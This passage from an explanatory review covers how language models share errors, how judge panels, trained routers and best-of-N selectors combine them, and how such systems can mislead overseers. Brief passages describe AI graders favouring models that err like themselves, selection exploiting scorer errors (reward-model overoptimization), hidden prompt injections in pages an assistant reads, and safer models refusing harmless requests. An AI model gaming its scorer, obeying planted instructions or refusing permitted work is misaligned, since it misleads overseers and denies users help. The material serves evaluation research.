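Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because question writers try to make wrong options tempting, and people who get a question wrong also tend to choose the same ones. For anyone choosing components, it matters more which models share the most errors. Kim and colleagues found more agreement on wrong answers between models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size. Even after they allowed for such features, more accurate models shared more errors. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

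Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, called CAPA. It compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they err independently, both are right on 81% of questions. Both are wrong on 1%, and they pick the same wrong option on a third of those, so their expected agreement is about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to every option, so two models that split their probability between the same options count as similar even if their final choices differ.

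Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. If that continues, an operator who upgrades every component will get fewer errors, but all the components will probably share a larger fraction of the errors that remain. These studies used multiple-choice questions and models that newer ones have since overtaken.

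*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more recent models. It tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option legal questions without internet access. Gemini was the most accurate, at 90.5%, while the majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

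At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if all 15 had guessed at random among four options, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The figure therefore doesn't establish Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer the questions. They also conclude that no unsupervised rule for combining the models can recover this knowledge, but the only rule they tested was a vote that gave the weakest model, with 57.7% accuracy, the same weight as Gemini. Shared errors certainly hurt this panel, and its weak members did too.

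### When panels and better weighting help

An operator who doesn't know which component is best may still gain from a panel. The 15 legal models were right 74.6% of the time on average, and their majority vote was almost ten percentage points more accurate, so voting did not amplify failures overall.

Panels sometimes beat their best member too. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from different companies at judging whether answers to factual questions matched reference answers. The paper measured agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

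| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Kohli reconciles the two studies by noting that panels naturally beat the *average* judge. But this panel also narrowly beat every one of its members on two of the three datasets. Its large lead over GPT-4 on Natural Questions was partly due to the prompt, though, because telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score there from 0.627 to 0.725. The simple task also helped the panel. Judges who are given the reference answer don't need to know the facts, so shared gaps in their knowledge do less harm.

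Choosing components for their differences can also help. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges in their pool of 32 and tried replacing one or two of them. On all four datasets, some replacement raised both the panel's accuracy and a measure of its diversity, even though the new judges ranked 15th or lower in accuracy. The accuracy gains were small, between one and eleven items per 1,000 for the replacements that added the most diversity. Luck may account for part of these gains, because Li and colleagues chose the panels using the same items they scored them on. They report similar gains on the full versions of the three language datasets.

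A cleverer rule can also try to separate good judgment from shared bias. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, treat each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's true quality and hidden influences that affect several judges, such as a liking for long answers. The version for numerical scores works in four steps:

1. Calculate how each pair of judges' scores vary together once the other judges' scores are taken into account.
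2. Split this pattern into a few direct links between particular judges and a small number of hidden factors that affect many judges at once.
3. Treat the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as bias.
4. Weight the judges by how strongly they reflect the quality factor.

None of these steps needs correct answers. Across 12 benchmarks, the method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges. Step 3 is the weak point, because the strongest factor will be length if length affects all the judges' scores more than quality does. The method also requires the bias to vary in strength from judge to judge. If every judge gave the same bonus for length, quality and length would form a single factor, and no analysis of the scores alone could separate them. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor when its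 strength is in doubt.

### What training an arbiter can recover

Kohli argues that correlation between judges is the bottleneck and that no weighting scheme can overcome it. The evidence is a test of several ways to combine the nine votes. One, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone. Another weights each judge by its accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers to some items. None of the stable methods closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

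Weighting judges by accuracy was a weak test of what a trained arbiter could do. On MNLI the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so their weights were nearly equal. Any five judges outweighed any four, and weighting could change the result only on the 11 items where the vote was tied. Putting all the weight on the best single judge closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Kohli points out that finding that judge also requires correct answers, but a second-level model is already trained on held-out correct answers. The super learner theorem implies that, with enough of them, such a model should do about as well as the best judge.

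Kohli's counts for MNLI show how much room for improvement remains. All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. On the other 659, some judges were right and others wrong, so the choice of judge mattered. A judge picked at random would have been right on 58% of these contested items, and the majority vote and the best judge each got 65%. On 229 of them, at least one judge had the right label but the majority vote was wrong. Some of those judges were probably guessing, so even an excellent arbiter couldn't recover all 229. Still, shared errors can make the majority vote wrong when an arbiter could find the right answer among the components. To find it, the arbiter needs evidence beyond the votes, such as features of the request that reveal which component tends to be right. How well routers learn to do this is an empirical question.

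A router or selector can only return a label that some judge gave, so it cannot correctly label the 51 items that every judge got wrong. A stacked model can produce a label that no judge gave. But unanimous panels were right 91% of the time on MNLI, so overruling them would improve accuracy only if the model could recognise a kind of item on which they are usually wrong.

Training can correct an error that is the same everywhere, like that of Wolpert's adder. Errors that vary from question to question are harder to correct, as Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) show in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small and mid-sized open models to questions asking for order-of-magnitude estimates. They split each error into three parts: the model's overall bias, its typical extra error on that question, and random variation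 between answers.

For the median model, question-specific errors made up about 91% of the variance in its errors. Averaging thirty answers from one model removes most of the random variation but leaves the other errors, so it reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%. A correction trained on questions with known answers increased the team's improvement over a single answer to 4.3% by removing the overall bias, but the question-specific errors stayed as large as before.

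Mixing models helped somewhat more. A team of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each one, but none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Letting copies of a model see and revise each other's answers reduced disagreement within teams by 93% but barely changed the question-specific error. An overseer who saw only the final answers of such a team would see near-perfect agreement, even though the answers were hardly more accurate than before.

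Shared errors also distort the labels when developers train an arbiter on another model's grades. Suppose a component gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and the grader, which marks answers by comparing them with its own, gets 200 wrong. Both are wrong on 150 questions and give the same wrong answer on 90 of those. The grader then approves 90 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, so the component appears 74% accurate when it is 70% accurate.

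Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to grade other models. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate models. Goel and colleagues tested graders that judged free-text answers directly and found that all nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

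An arbiter trained on such grades would learn to prefer components that make the same mistakes as the grader. If the pharmacy's grader also graded ibuprofen as safe with lisinopril, more training data from the same grader wouldn't help. The developers would need some labels from a source that doesn't make that mistake, such as a pharmacist.

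## How well do trained routers choose, on familiar and unfamiliar requests?

In 2026, several research groups measured how well trained routers predict which component is likely to succeed on a request. On familiar kinds of request, good routers did much better than a random pick and slightly better than the best single component. On unfamiliar kinds, the advantage over the best single component often disappeared, and some routers did worse than a random pick.

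### Training and scoring a router

Developers usually begin by running every component on questions with known answers and recording the results, as Sakana did with Fugu. They train the router on some of the questions to predict each component's chance of success from the question's text, and they test it on the rest. In use, the router picks the component with the highest predicted chance, often after subtracting a penalty for cost.

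One of the simplest methods is *nearest-neighbour* routing. A text encoder converts each question into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. For a new question, the router finds the training questions with the closest embeddings and picks the component that did best on them. Suppose the ten training questions closest to the one about ibuprofen and lisinopril also ask about taking two medicines together, and the small model got six right, the mid-priced model eight and the expensive model nine. The router then picks the expensive model. If the training data contains no such questions, the ten closest might instead be simple ones about headaches that all three models got right. A cost penalty would then lead the router to pick the small model.

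Testers can score a router without running the components again by looking up the recorded result of the component it chose for each test question. The same records give the scores of a random pick, the best single component and the oracle. The oracle's lead over the best single component is the share of questions that the best component gets wrong and some other component gets right.

### Familiar requests

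Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, recorded the results of 33 models on 21 datasets, with 20 small open models tested on 15 of the datasets and 13 larger models on 10. They trained routers on a random 70% of the questions and tested them on the other 30%, so the training data included questions from every dataset in the test. The table gives average scores across datasets, in percent.

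| | 20 small models | 13 larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 48.79 | 53.45 |
| Best single component | 68.01 | 65.96 |
| Best router | 71.94 | 68.58 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.10 | 69.16 |
| Oracle | 91.64 | 85.66 |

The best router, Avengers, closed 17% of the gap between the best single component and the oracle for the small models, and 13% for the larger ones. It sorts the training questions into 64 clusters by their embeddings and, for each cluster, uses the model that scored best on it. It trains no neural network, yet it scored about the same as a router with 14 billion trainable parameters.

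Another router, RouterDC, did less well. It scored 61.33 on the small models, well above a random pick but almost seven points below the best single component. On MathBench, one of the mathematics datasets, it did worse than a random pick, getting 57.8% right compared with 68.4%, although each test included only about 45 MathBench questions.

OpenRouter's commercial router averaged 49.7% on nine of the datasets, while GPT-5, one of the models it could choose, averaged 65.6%. The router's pool also contained many weaker models that the benchmark didn't test, so these figures don't show whether it beat a random pick from that pool.

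Routers did worst when few components could answer. On questions that at most three of the 20 small models got right, the Avengers router was right 24.6% of the time. Picking a model at random would have been right at most 15% of the time, so the router had learned something about which model to use.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *The Routing Plateau*, which compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods were within 0.22 percentage points of each other on average. Even the best methods fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of the oracle. Nearest-neighbour routing was among the leaders on every benchmark.

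Their explanation is that routers mostly learn which components are strong in general. On questions that few components answered correctly, the correct answers came fairly evenly from across the pool, but routers still picked the generally strongest components about as often as on other questions. These hard questions made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark and accounted for 53% to 81% of the shortfall from the oracle.

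Some pairs of leading routers, though, picked different components on as many as 70% of questions. The typical difference in accuracy was still about half a point or less, because the questions that only one router got right were balanced by those that only the other got right. If an operator replaces one good router with another, the failure rate may therefore stay the same while different customers get the wrong answers, and an overseer who tracks only the average wouldn't notice the change.

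Lu and colleagues expanded one training set from 23,027 questions to 302,371, used a larger text encoder and trained the encoder together with the router. These changes raised the accuracy of eight routers by only 1.24 points on average and left them 13.3 points below the oracle. When one component was right and another was wrong, the improved routers ranked the right one higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

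### How much of the gap could any router close?

The oracle uses information that a router doesn't have. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, therefore distinguish it from the best possible router. Let *Z* be whatever the router sees before choosing, such as the text of the request:

- best single component = the highest value, over components *m*, of P(*m* succeeds)
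- best possible router = the average, over requests, of the highest value of P(*m* succeeds | *Z*)
- oracle = P(at least one component succeeds)

The best possible router does at least as well as the best single component, and the oracle does at least as well as the best possible router. Suppose that on some kind of question component A succeeds 60% of the time and component B 50%, independently, and nothing in the text shows which will succeed. The best possible router always picks A and is right 60% of the time, which is the most that training could achieve. The oracle is right 80% of the time, because both components fail on only 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of questions.

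Lucky guesses can also create such gaps, as in the test on Colombian law. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions in *LLMRouterBench*, the best model got 59.3% right and the oracle got 97.0%. If 20 models guessed at random, the oracle would get 99.7%.

Guessing can't explain the whole gap between the best single model and the oracle. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small models on four benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers that are hard to guess. On GSM8K, the best single model got 66.0% right and the oracle got 86.0%. The best router beat the best single model by 1.5 points, closing 7.5% of the gap. On the other three benchmarks, which are multiple-choice, the best router closed between 7.6% and 14.4% of the gap.

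Each benchmark had only 200 to 300 questions, so even these gains are uncertain. Shihab and colleagues calculated confidence intervals that account for picking the best model and the best router after seeing the results. For the eleven strategies they compared (always using one of the eight models, or following one of three routers), the intervals don't rule out a true gain of zero over the best single model. They also don't rule out a better router, since they cover only the strategies tested.

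A model's answer to the same question can also vary between runs, which could make the oracle look better than it is. To test this, Lu and colleagues ran the models ten times on one of their benchmarks and counted a model as right on a question only if most of its answers were right. About 93% of the gap between the oracle and the best router remained, so chance variation between runs explains little of it on that benchmark. However, a model that makes the same lucky guess every time would still count as right.

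Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, argues that a simple table matching task types to models could do most of what a trained router is supposed to do. The study tested 14 recent models on 294 questions, covering seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. Between two runs with identical settings, 5.37% of the individual scores changed, which is a reason to distrust a router's lead of a point or two on a test of this size. Lee counted an answer as right only if the model got it right both times. The best single model got 245 questions right. For 29 of the other 49, at least one other model was right. Assigning one fixed model to each type of task would recover 21 of those 29, and assigning models by language as well would recover two more.

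However, Lee chose the models for the table using the same questions that measured its success. With 14 models and only 42 questions per type of task, some models probably came out best by luck. The larger benchmark by Li and colleagues gives a less favourable estimate. Choosing the best model for each dataset, even with hindsight, closed only 22% of the gap to the oracle for the small models and 16% for the larger ones. Their best routers scored about a point lower than this method, so most of what those routers achieved may have come from recognising the type of task, but that doesn't mean task type explains most of the gap.

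A router might also choose better if it could see the start of a component's output, as Lu and colleagues suggest. But even reading complete outputs, as a selector does, doesn't guarantee a better choice. On ARC-Challenge, a science question benchmark, Shihab and colleagues found that a verifier that read every model's answer got 89.3% right, compared with 88.7% for the best router and 87.3% for the best single model. The verifier didn't do as well on the other benchmarks.

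### Commercial routers against a weighted coin

Companies use routers mostly to save money, so a fair test should also take cost into account. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers, including those of OpenRouter, Microsoft and vLLM, in 14 settings. The 800 questions covered eight areas, such as coding, mathematics and office work. They compared each router with choosing at random between the cheap Gemini 3.7 Flash and the expensive Claude Opus 5, with the odds set so that the average cost matched the router's.

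None of the routers beat the coin. Their accuracy was 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points lower, and only vLLM's router was within the margin of error. That router had an advantage, because the researchers had fitted it to their own training data. The researchers chose the coin's two models knowing that Opus 5 was the most accurate and Flash was strong for its price, so the coin may have benefited from some hindsight. But the routers also failed to beat a coin restricted to models they could have used.

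The coin flip was between two good models, while most of the routers chose from much larger pools. A router can therefore do worse than the coin flip and still do better than a random pick from its own pool, so these results don't mean that the routers amplified failures.

Wang and colleagues blame four habits, three of which follow from trying to get the most right answers for the money. The first is giving the hardest questions to weak models. In a standard model of test results, a component with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability σ(θ − *d*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The gain from using a strong component (θ₁) in place of a weak one (θ₂) is:

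gain = σ(θ₁ − *d*) − σ(θ₂ − *d*)

If the strong component has an ability of 2 and the weak one 0, using the strong one raises accuracy by 46 percentage points at a difficulty of 1. At a difficulty of 5 the gain is only 4 points, because the strong component is right 5% of the time and the weak one 1%. A router with a limited budget therefore gets more right answers by reserving the strong component for moderately hard questions. Wang and colleagues think users would want the strong component to attempt the hardest questions too, but they accept that this is a value judgment. Accuracy alone can't settle it, because two wrong answers count the same even if one is marked as uncertain and the other could get someone hurt.

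The second habit is using strong models where answers are short. Providers charge by the amount of text, so a short answer from an expensive model costs little. In one test, Wang and colleagues used a cheap model for most questions and an expensive one only for the 20% with the shortest answers. Accuracy was 1.6 points lower than when the expensive model got the hardest 20%, and the cost was 1.5% as high. In five of the 14 settings, the commercial routers tended to send questions with longer answers to cheaper models, even though those questions are usually harder. The customer asking about ibuprofen and lisinopril might benefit from this habit, but a customer who lists nine medicines and needs a long answer would be more likely to get the small model.

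The third habit is to sort questions by the kind of dataset they come from and send nearly all questions of each kind to the same model, whatever their difficulty. A router trained on hard mathematics questions may then use an expensive model for simple arithmetic. More worryingly, a router trained on easy health questions may use a cheap model for dangerous ones.

The fourth problem is the choice of models in the pool. Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so a router could gain little by choosing between them. Wang and colleagues built a router for this pair that avoided the other three problems, and it did no better than choosing at random. They also estimated that, if a router knew exactly how difficult each question was, a pool of two models would never be more than one point worse than the best larger pool. An operator may therefore gain more from choosing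 components well than from training a better router.

### A router that learned to ignore the request

A router can look accurate in testing while making the same choice nearly every time. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) ran four Gemma 4 models of increasing size, one of which also served as the judge, on 51,689 questions. They labelled each question with the smallest model whose answer got full marks. They then trained three routers to predict these labels, using 12,000 everyday instructions, 79.3% of which were labelled with the smallest model.

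The three routers predicted the right label between 79.3% and 79.4% of the time, no more often than a rule that always chooses the smallest model. Two of them never correctly chose a larger model, and the third almost never did. As a check, Garg and Sagtani trained a router on random numbers instead of information about each question. In another check, they shuffled the labels. Accuracy was still 79.3% both times, which shows that a router could reach it without learning anything about the questions.

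Training with all four labels counted equally led the router to use every model, but its accuracy fell to 41.6%. That figure overstates the damage, because it counts choosing a larger model than necessary as an error. For the pharmacy, that error costs a little money, while choosing a model that is too small could cause a patient to lose a kidney.

The collapse did the most harm on medical exam questions, which were absent from the training data. The router's accuracy was 39.2% on these questions, compared with 78.7% on everyday instructions. By the answer key, the smallest model got 42.9% of the medical questions right, and the others got 59.0%, 78.4% and 83.3%. Picking among the four at random would therefore fail about 34% of the time, while always choosing the smallest would fail 57% of the time. This is a clear case of an arbiter amplifying failures, and the router's score on everyday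 instructions did not reveal the problem.

One medical question was about which supplement to recommend for a five-day-old breastfed boy. The router chose the smallest model, which answered "Rickets", the disease the supplement prevents. The two largest models answered correctly.

The judge's grades were also misleading. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it gave the largest model full marks on 58.3% of questions, although the model chose the right option on 82.1% of the questions where its choice could be read. One reason was a length limit that cut off many answers. The judge also graded the smallest model too low, but by less, so the measured benefit of switching to the largest model was 15.9 points, compared with 28.9 points using the answer key. A router trained on those grades would have received a weaker signal to use the largest model on the questions where it helped most.

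An uneven training set could have a similar effect on a fuser. If developers used reinforcement learning to reward a fuser for each correct final answer, it could learn to recognise when a minority of its components has the better argument. But it could learn to side with a correct minority only from items where the majority is wrong and at least one component is right. If Kohli's nine judges were the components, copying the majority would earn the reward on 72% of the MNLI items, and another 23% would be items where only a minority was right. If items like these were much rarer, a fuser could score almost as well by counting votes and ignoring the arguments, just as Garg and Sagtani's routers could ignore the questions.

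### Unfamiliar requests

Random splits make a router's task easier, because the training data contain questions similar to each test question. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) created a distribution shift by leaving one dataset at a time out of training and testing the routers on it. They used two collections of results, RouterBench (11 models, seven datasets) and SPROUT (13 models, six datasets). They scored each router by the average quality of its answers minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 penalty levels.

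| | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single component, chosen on the training data | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| Nearest neighbours, text embeddings | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours, hidden states | 0.701 | 0.773 |
| Weighted datasets, hidden states | 0.716 | 0.777 |

Nearest-neighbour routing with ordinary text embeddings did no better than always using the same component, because the embeddings mainly reflect topic and source. When a question's own dataset was in the training data, more than 95% of the question's 100 nearest neighbours came from that dataset. When it wasn't, about 80% came from one other dataset with a similar topic or format. That dataset was rarely the one whose results best predicted which models would do well on the question.

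For the two lower rows, Torti and colleagues replaced the text embeddings with *hidden states* from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Hidden states are the numbers inside a language model after it has read a question but before it writes an answer. With them, a question's nearest neighbours more often needed the same answer format, but this explained only part of the improvement. The method in the last row estimates how much a question resembles each training dataset and uses those estimates as weights when averaging the models' results across datasets. This reduces the influence of any one misleading dataset.

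The gains are encouraging, but the test covers only 13 datasets. Torti and colleagues also chose which layer of Qwen to use after exploring RouterBench itself, although they report similar results with other layers. For the pharmacy, a more direct remedy is to add questions about drug interactions to the training data, but this works only for gaps that somebody has already noticed.

### Choosing for safety

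Distribution shift matters most for safety, because a router meant to reduce harm has to handle dangerous requests that its developers didn't foresee. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) shows that the usual way of testing routers can lead to the wrong conclusion under distribution shift. Testers often compare a router with the model that did best on the test requests, but an operator has to choose a model before those results are available.

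Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 10% of requests about weapons and 30% of those about fraud, and model B has the opposite rates. An operator with data only on weapons would choose A. If the test is then all about fraud, A's harm rate is 30%. A tester who looked at the test results before choosing would pick B and report a rate of 10%, but a router trained on the weapons data would have to choose without those results.

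Bhatti and Vaddina used results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public benchmark. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges rated it harmful. Each test contained only categories of request that were absent from the training data. The table gives the percentage of test requests that led to a harmful answer, for pools of two models (averaged over 200 pools) and for all 44.

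| | 2 models | 44 models |
|---|---|---|
| Single model chosen on the test requests | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| Single model chosen on the training requests | 23.0% | 11.3% |
| Router | 22.3% | 8.2% |

The router for all 44 models looks 8.2 points more harmful than the model chosen in hindsight, but it is 3.1 points less harmful than the model an operator could actually have chosen. The hindsight figure of 0.0% is especially misleading because it means that at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful answers in each group of test requests, though not necessarily the same one each time. Over all 393 requests, even the safest model gave harmful answers to 3.3%. The figures for 44 models rest on only five groups of test requests, so the router's advantage is uncertain.

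Bhatti and Vaddina also split the same requests at random, so that every category could appear in both training and testing. The model that was safest in training was usually close to the safest in testing. Choosing a model in hindsight, rather than from training results, gained only 0.3 points with a pool of two models and about 3 points with all 44, compared with more than 4 and 11 points in the table. The router could also learn which models handled which categories badly, and it beat the model chosen in hindsight at every pool size. When whole categories were missing from training, the router never beat the hindsight choice, because it could not learn this about the test categories, while the hindsight choice still used results from them.

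*LLMRouterBench* also chose its best single component with hindsight, but this unfair comparison doesn't undermine its main results. Bhatti and Vaddina found that it made no difference with the benchmark's random splits and full pool.

In 82% to 91% of the tests on unfamiliar categories, the safety router sent every request to one model, the same one an operator would have chosen from the training data. Almost all of its average advantage came from the remaining tests, where it tended to pick a better single model. The system has 44 models and a trained router, but on these categories it usually behaves like one model, so an overseer could wrongly assume that it adapts to each request.

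Reducing harm can also make a system less useful. In Bhatti and Vaddina's study, the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A router trained only to avoid harmful answers would tend to favour such models. The pharmacy's assistant might then refuse to tell customers the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, which they need to know to take it safely.

Some dangers appear only after the router has chosen a model. For example, a web page or email that an assistant reads during a task may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such tasks, even a perfect router would have reduced harm by at most two points if it had to choose a model before the task began.

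Developers can also build safety into the routing criterion, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, did with a router called SCRouter. It chooses among 12 open models and 12 limits on the length of the answer. For each request it does the following:

1. Estimate the probability *w* that the request is security-sensitive, for instance because it asks for something harmful or contains malicious instructions.
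2. Predict two scores for every combination of model and length limit, one for usefulness and one for security.
3. Combine them as (1 − *w*) × usefulness + *w* × security.
4. Pick the combination with the best balance of this score and cost.

Scoring security and usefulness separately helps because the most useful models aren't always the safest. Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first of the 12 models for security but ninth for usefulness. On security-sensitive requests, SCRouter closed 72.0% of the gap between a random choice and the oracle, while the strongest competing router overall, R2-Router, closed 39.1%. On requests from unfamiliar sources, SCRouter closed 47.3% of the gap and R2-Router only 0.3%. Two other routers, CARROT-Linear and NIRT, scored −9.1% and −14.3%, doing worse than a random choice at similar cost. Like the collapsed router on medical questions, they amplified failures on requests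 they hadn't been trained for.

Including safety in the criterion has therefore helped, compared with routers that ignore it. But the scores are measured relative to a random choice, so they don't show that SCRouter is safer than the best single model for security. A much simpler system could send every request that looks security-sensitive to Foundation-Sec-8B and everything else to the most useful model. To find out whether the router is worth having, an operator should compare it with that system, choosing the system's two models on the training data and testing on kinds of request that neither has seen.

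## Does picking the highest-scored output amplify errors?

A selector relies on a *scorer*, the model or program that gives each output a score. Every scorer makes some errors, and picking the highest score favours outputs whose scores are too high. Most research on this concerns *best-of-N* selection, in which one model answers the same request N times and the highest-scored output is selected. The same reasoning applies when the outputs come from different components. Some systems could do both, for instance by drawing 30 answers from each of the pharmacy's three models.

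### Why the winner's score is too high

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. When an analyst chooses the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average, as with the portfolios discussed earlier. With three equally valuable options and estimates with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average.

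The overestimate is smaller when the options differ more, because the highest-scored option is then usually the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and at 0.07 when they are 3 apart. These figures come from a correction to their paper, which originally gave 0.22 and 0.00.

To see how the effect grows with the number of outputs, suppose each output's score is its true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

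1. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2.
2. The highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. The highest score is √2 times as large, so it averages 2.18 or 3.55.
3. Quality and error have the same distribution and count equally towards the score, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The winner's expected quality is therefore 1.09 or 1.77.

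| Outputs | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

In this model, selection never amplifies failures. A random pick has an expected quality of 0, so picking the highest-scored output helps however many candidates there are. But the amount by which the score overestimates the selected output's quality grows as fast as the quality itself. An overseer who judged the product by the scores of its selected outputs would think it twice as good as it is.

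The obvious remedy is to shrink the scores. For normal distributions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule that quality accounts for this share of a score's distance from the average:

share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Multiplying every score by the same share corrects the overestimate but doesn't change which output scores highest. The choice can change only if the scorer is less reliable for some components than for others. Say the error variance is 1 for component A's outputs and 9 for component B's, so the shares are 1/2 and 1/10. If A's output scores 2 and B's scores 5, their expected qualities are 1 and 0.5. A selector using the raw scores would pick B's output, and one using the corrected scores would pick A's. Estimating the variances requires outputs of known quality from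 every component, and new ones whenever a vendor replaces a model.

### When a larger choice leads to a worse pick

Errors are *heavy-tailed* if extreme ones are much more common than in a normal distribution, where they are very rare. Heavy-tailed errors can undo the benefit of picking the highest-scored output. Suppose half of all outputs are right, and a scorer gives every right output a higher score than every wrong one, except that a glitch gives 1% of outputs an enormous score. The table shows how often the highest-scored output is right if the glitch can affect any output, and if it affects only wrong ones (still 1% of all outputs).

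| Outputs | Glitch affects any output | Glitch affects only wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 96% | 93% |
| 100 | 68% | 37% |
| 500 | 50% | 1% |

Seven outputs probably include a right one and no glitch, but 500 almost certainly include a glitch, so the winner is either a random output or a wrong one. Yet developers who tested this scorer only on pairs of one right and one wrong output would have little reason to worry. It would prefer the right one about 99% of the time in the case where the winner among 500 is random, and 98% in the case where it is wrong.

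Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out how different kinds of scoring error affect the winner's quality when quality has an upper and a lower limit. If the errors are normal and independent of quality, the winner's quality keeps improving as N grows. If the probability of an error falls off exponentially with its size, quality levels off, and if the errors are heavy-tailed, it eventually returns to that of a random pick. Even normal errors can make the winner worse than a random pick if they are larger for bad outputs than for good ones. In one simulation where selection failed in this way, the scorer still ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time.

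Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had measured such a decline in 2022, using *reward models*, which are models trained to predict which of two outputs people will prefer. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so a large reward model played the role of the humans and its scores counted as true quality. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used them to select among up to 60,000 outputs. True quality first rose and then fell as the choice grew. It followed this curve:

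true quality = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d*² = log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

*d* measures how strongly selection changes the mix of outputs. The constants α and β depend on the scorer, and quality peaks at *d* = α/2β. The decline after that is gradual because *d* grows slowly, from about 2.4 with 1,000 outputs to 3.2 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues point out that the normal model above can't explain any decline, so something else must have contributed, such as heavier tails.

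Training the scorer on more data delays the problem, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard of truth. They trained scorers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true quality each could reach with the best choice of *N*. This peak rose in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. In theory, then, an operator should let *d*² grow no faster than log *M*.

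The rise and fall has a simple explanation in Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They prove that the shortfall from a good set of outputs is at most about

*C*/*N* + ε√*N*

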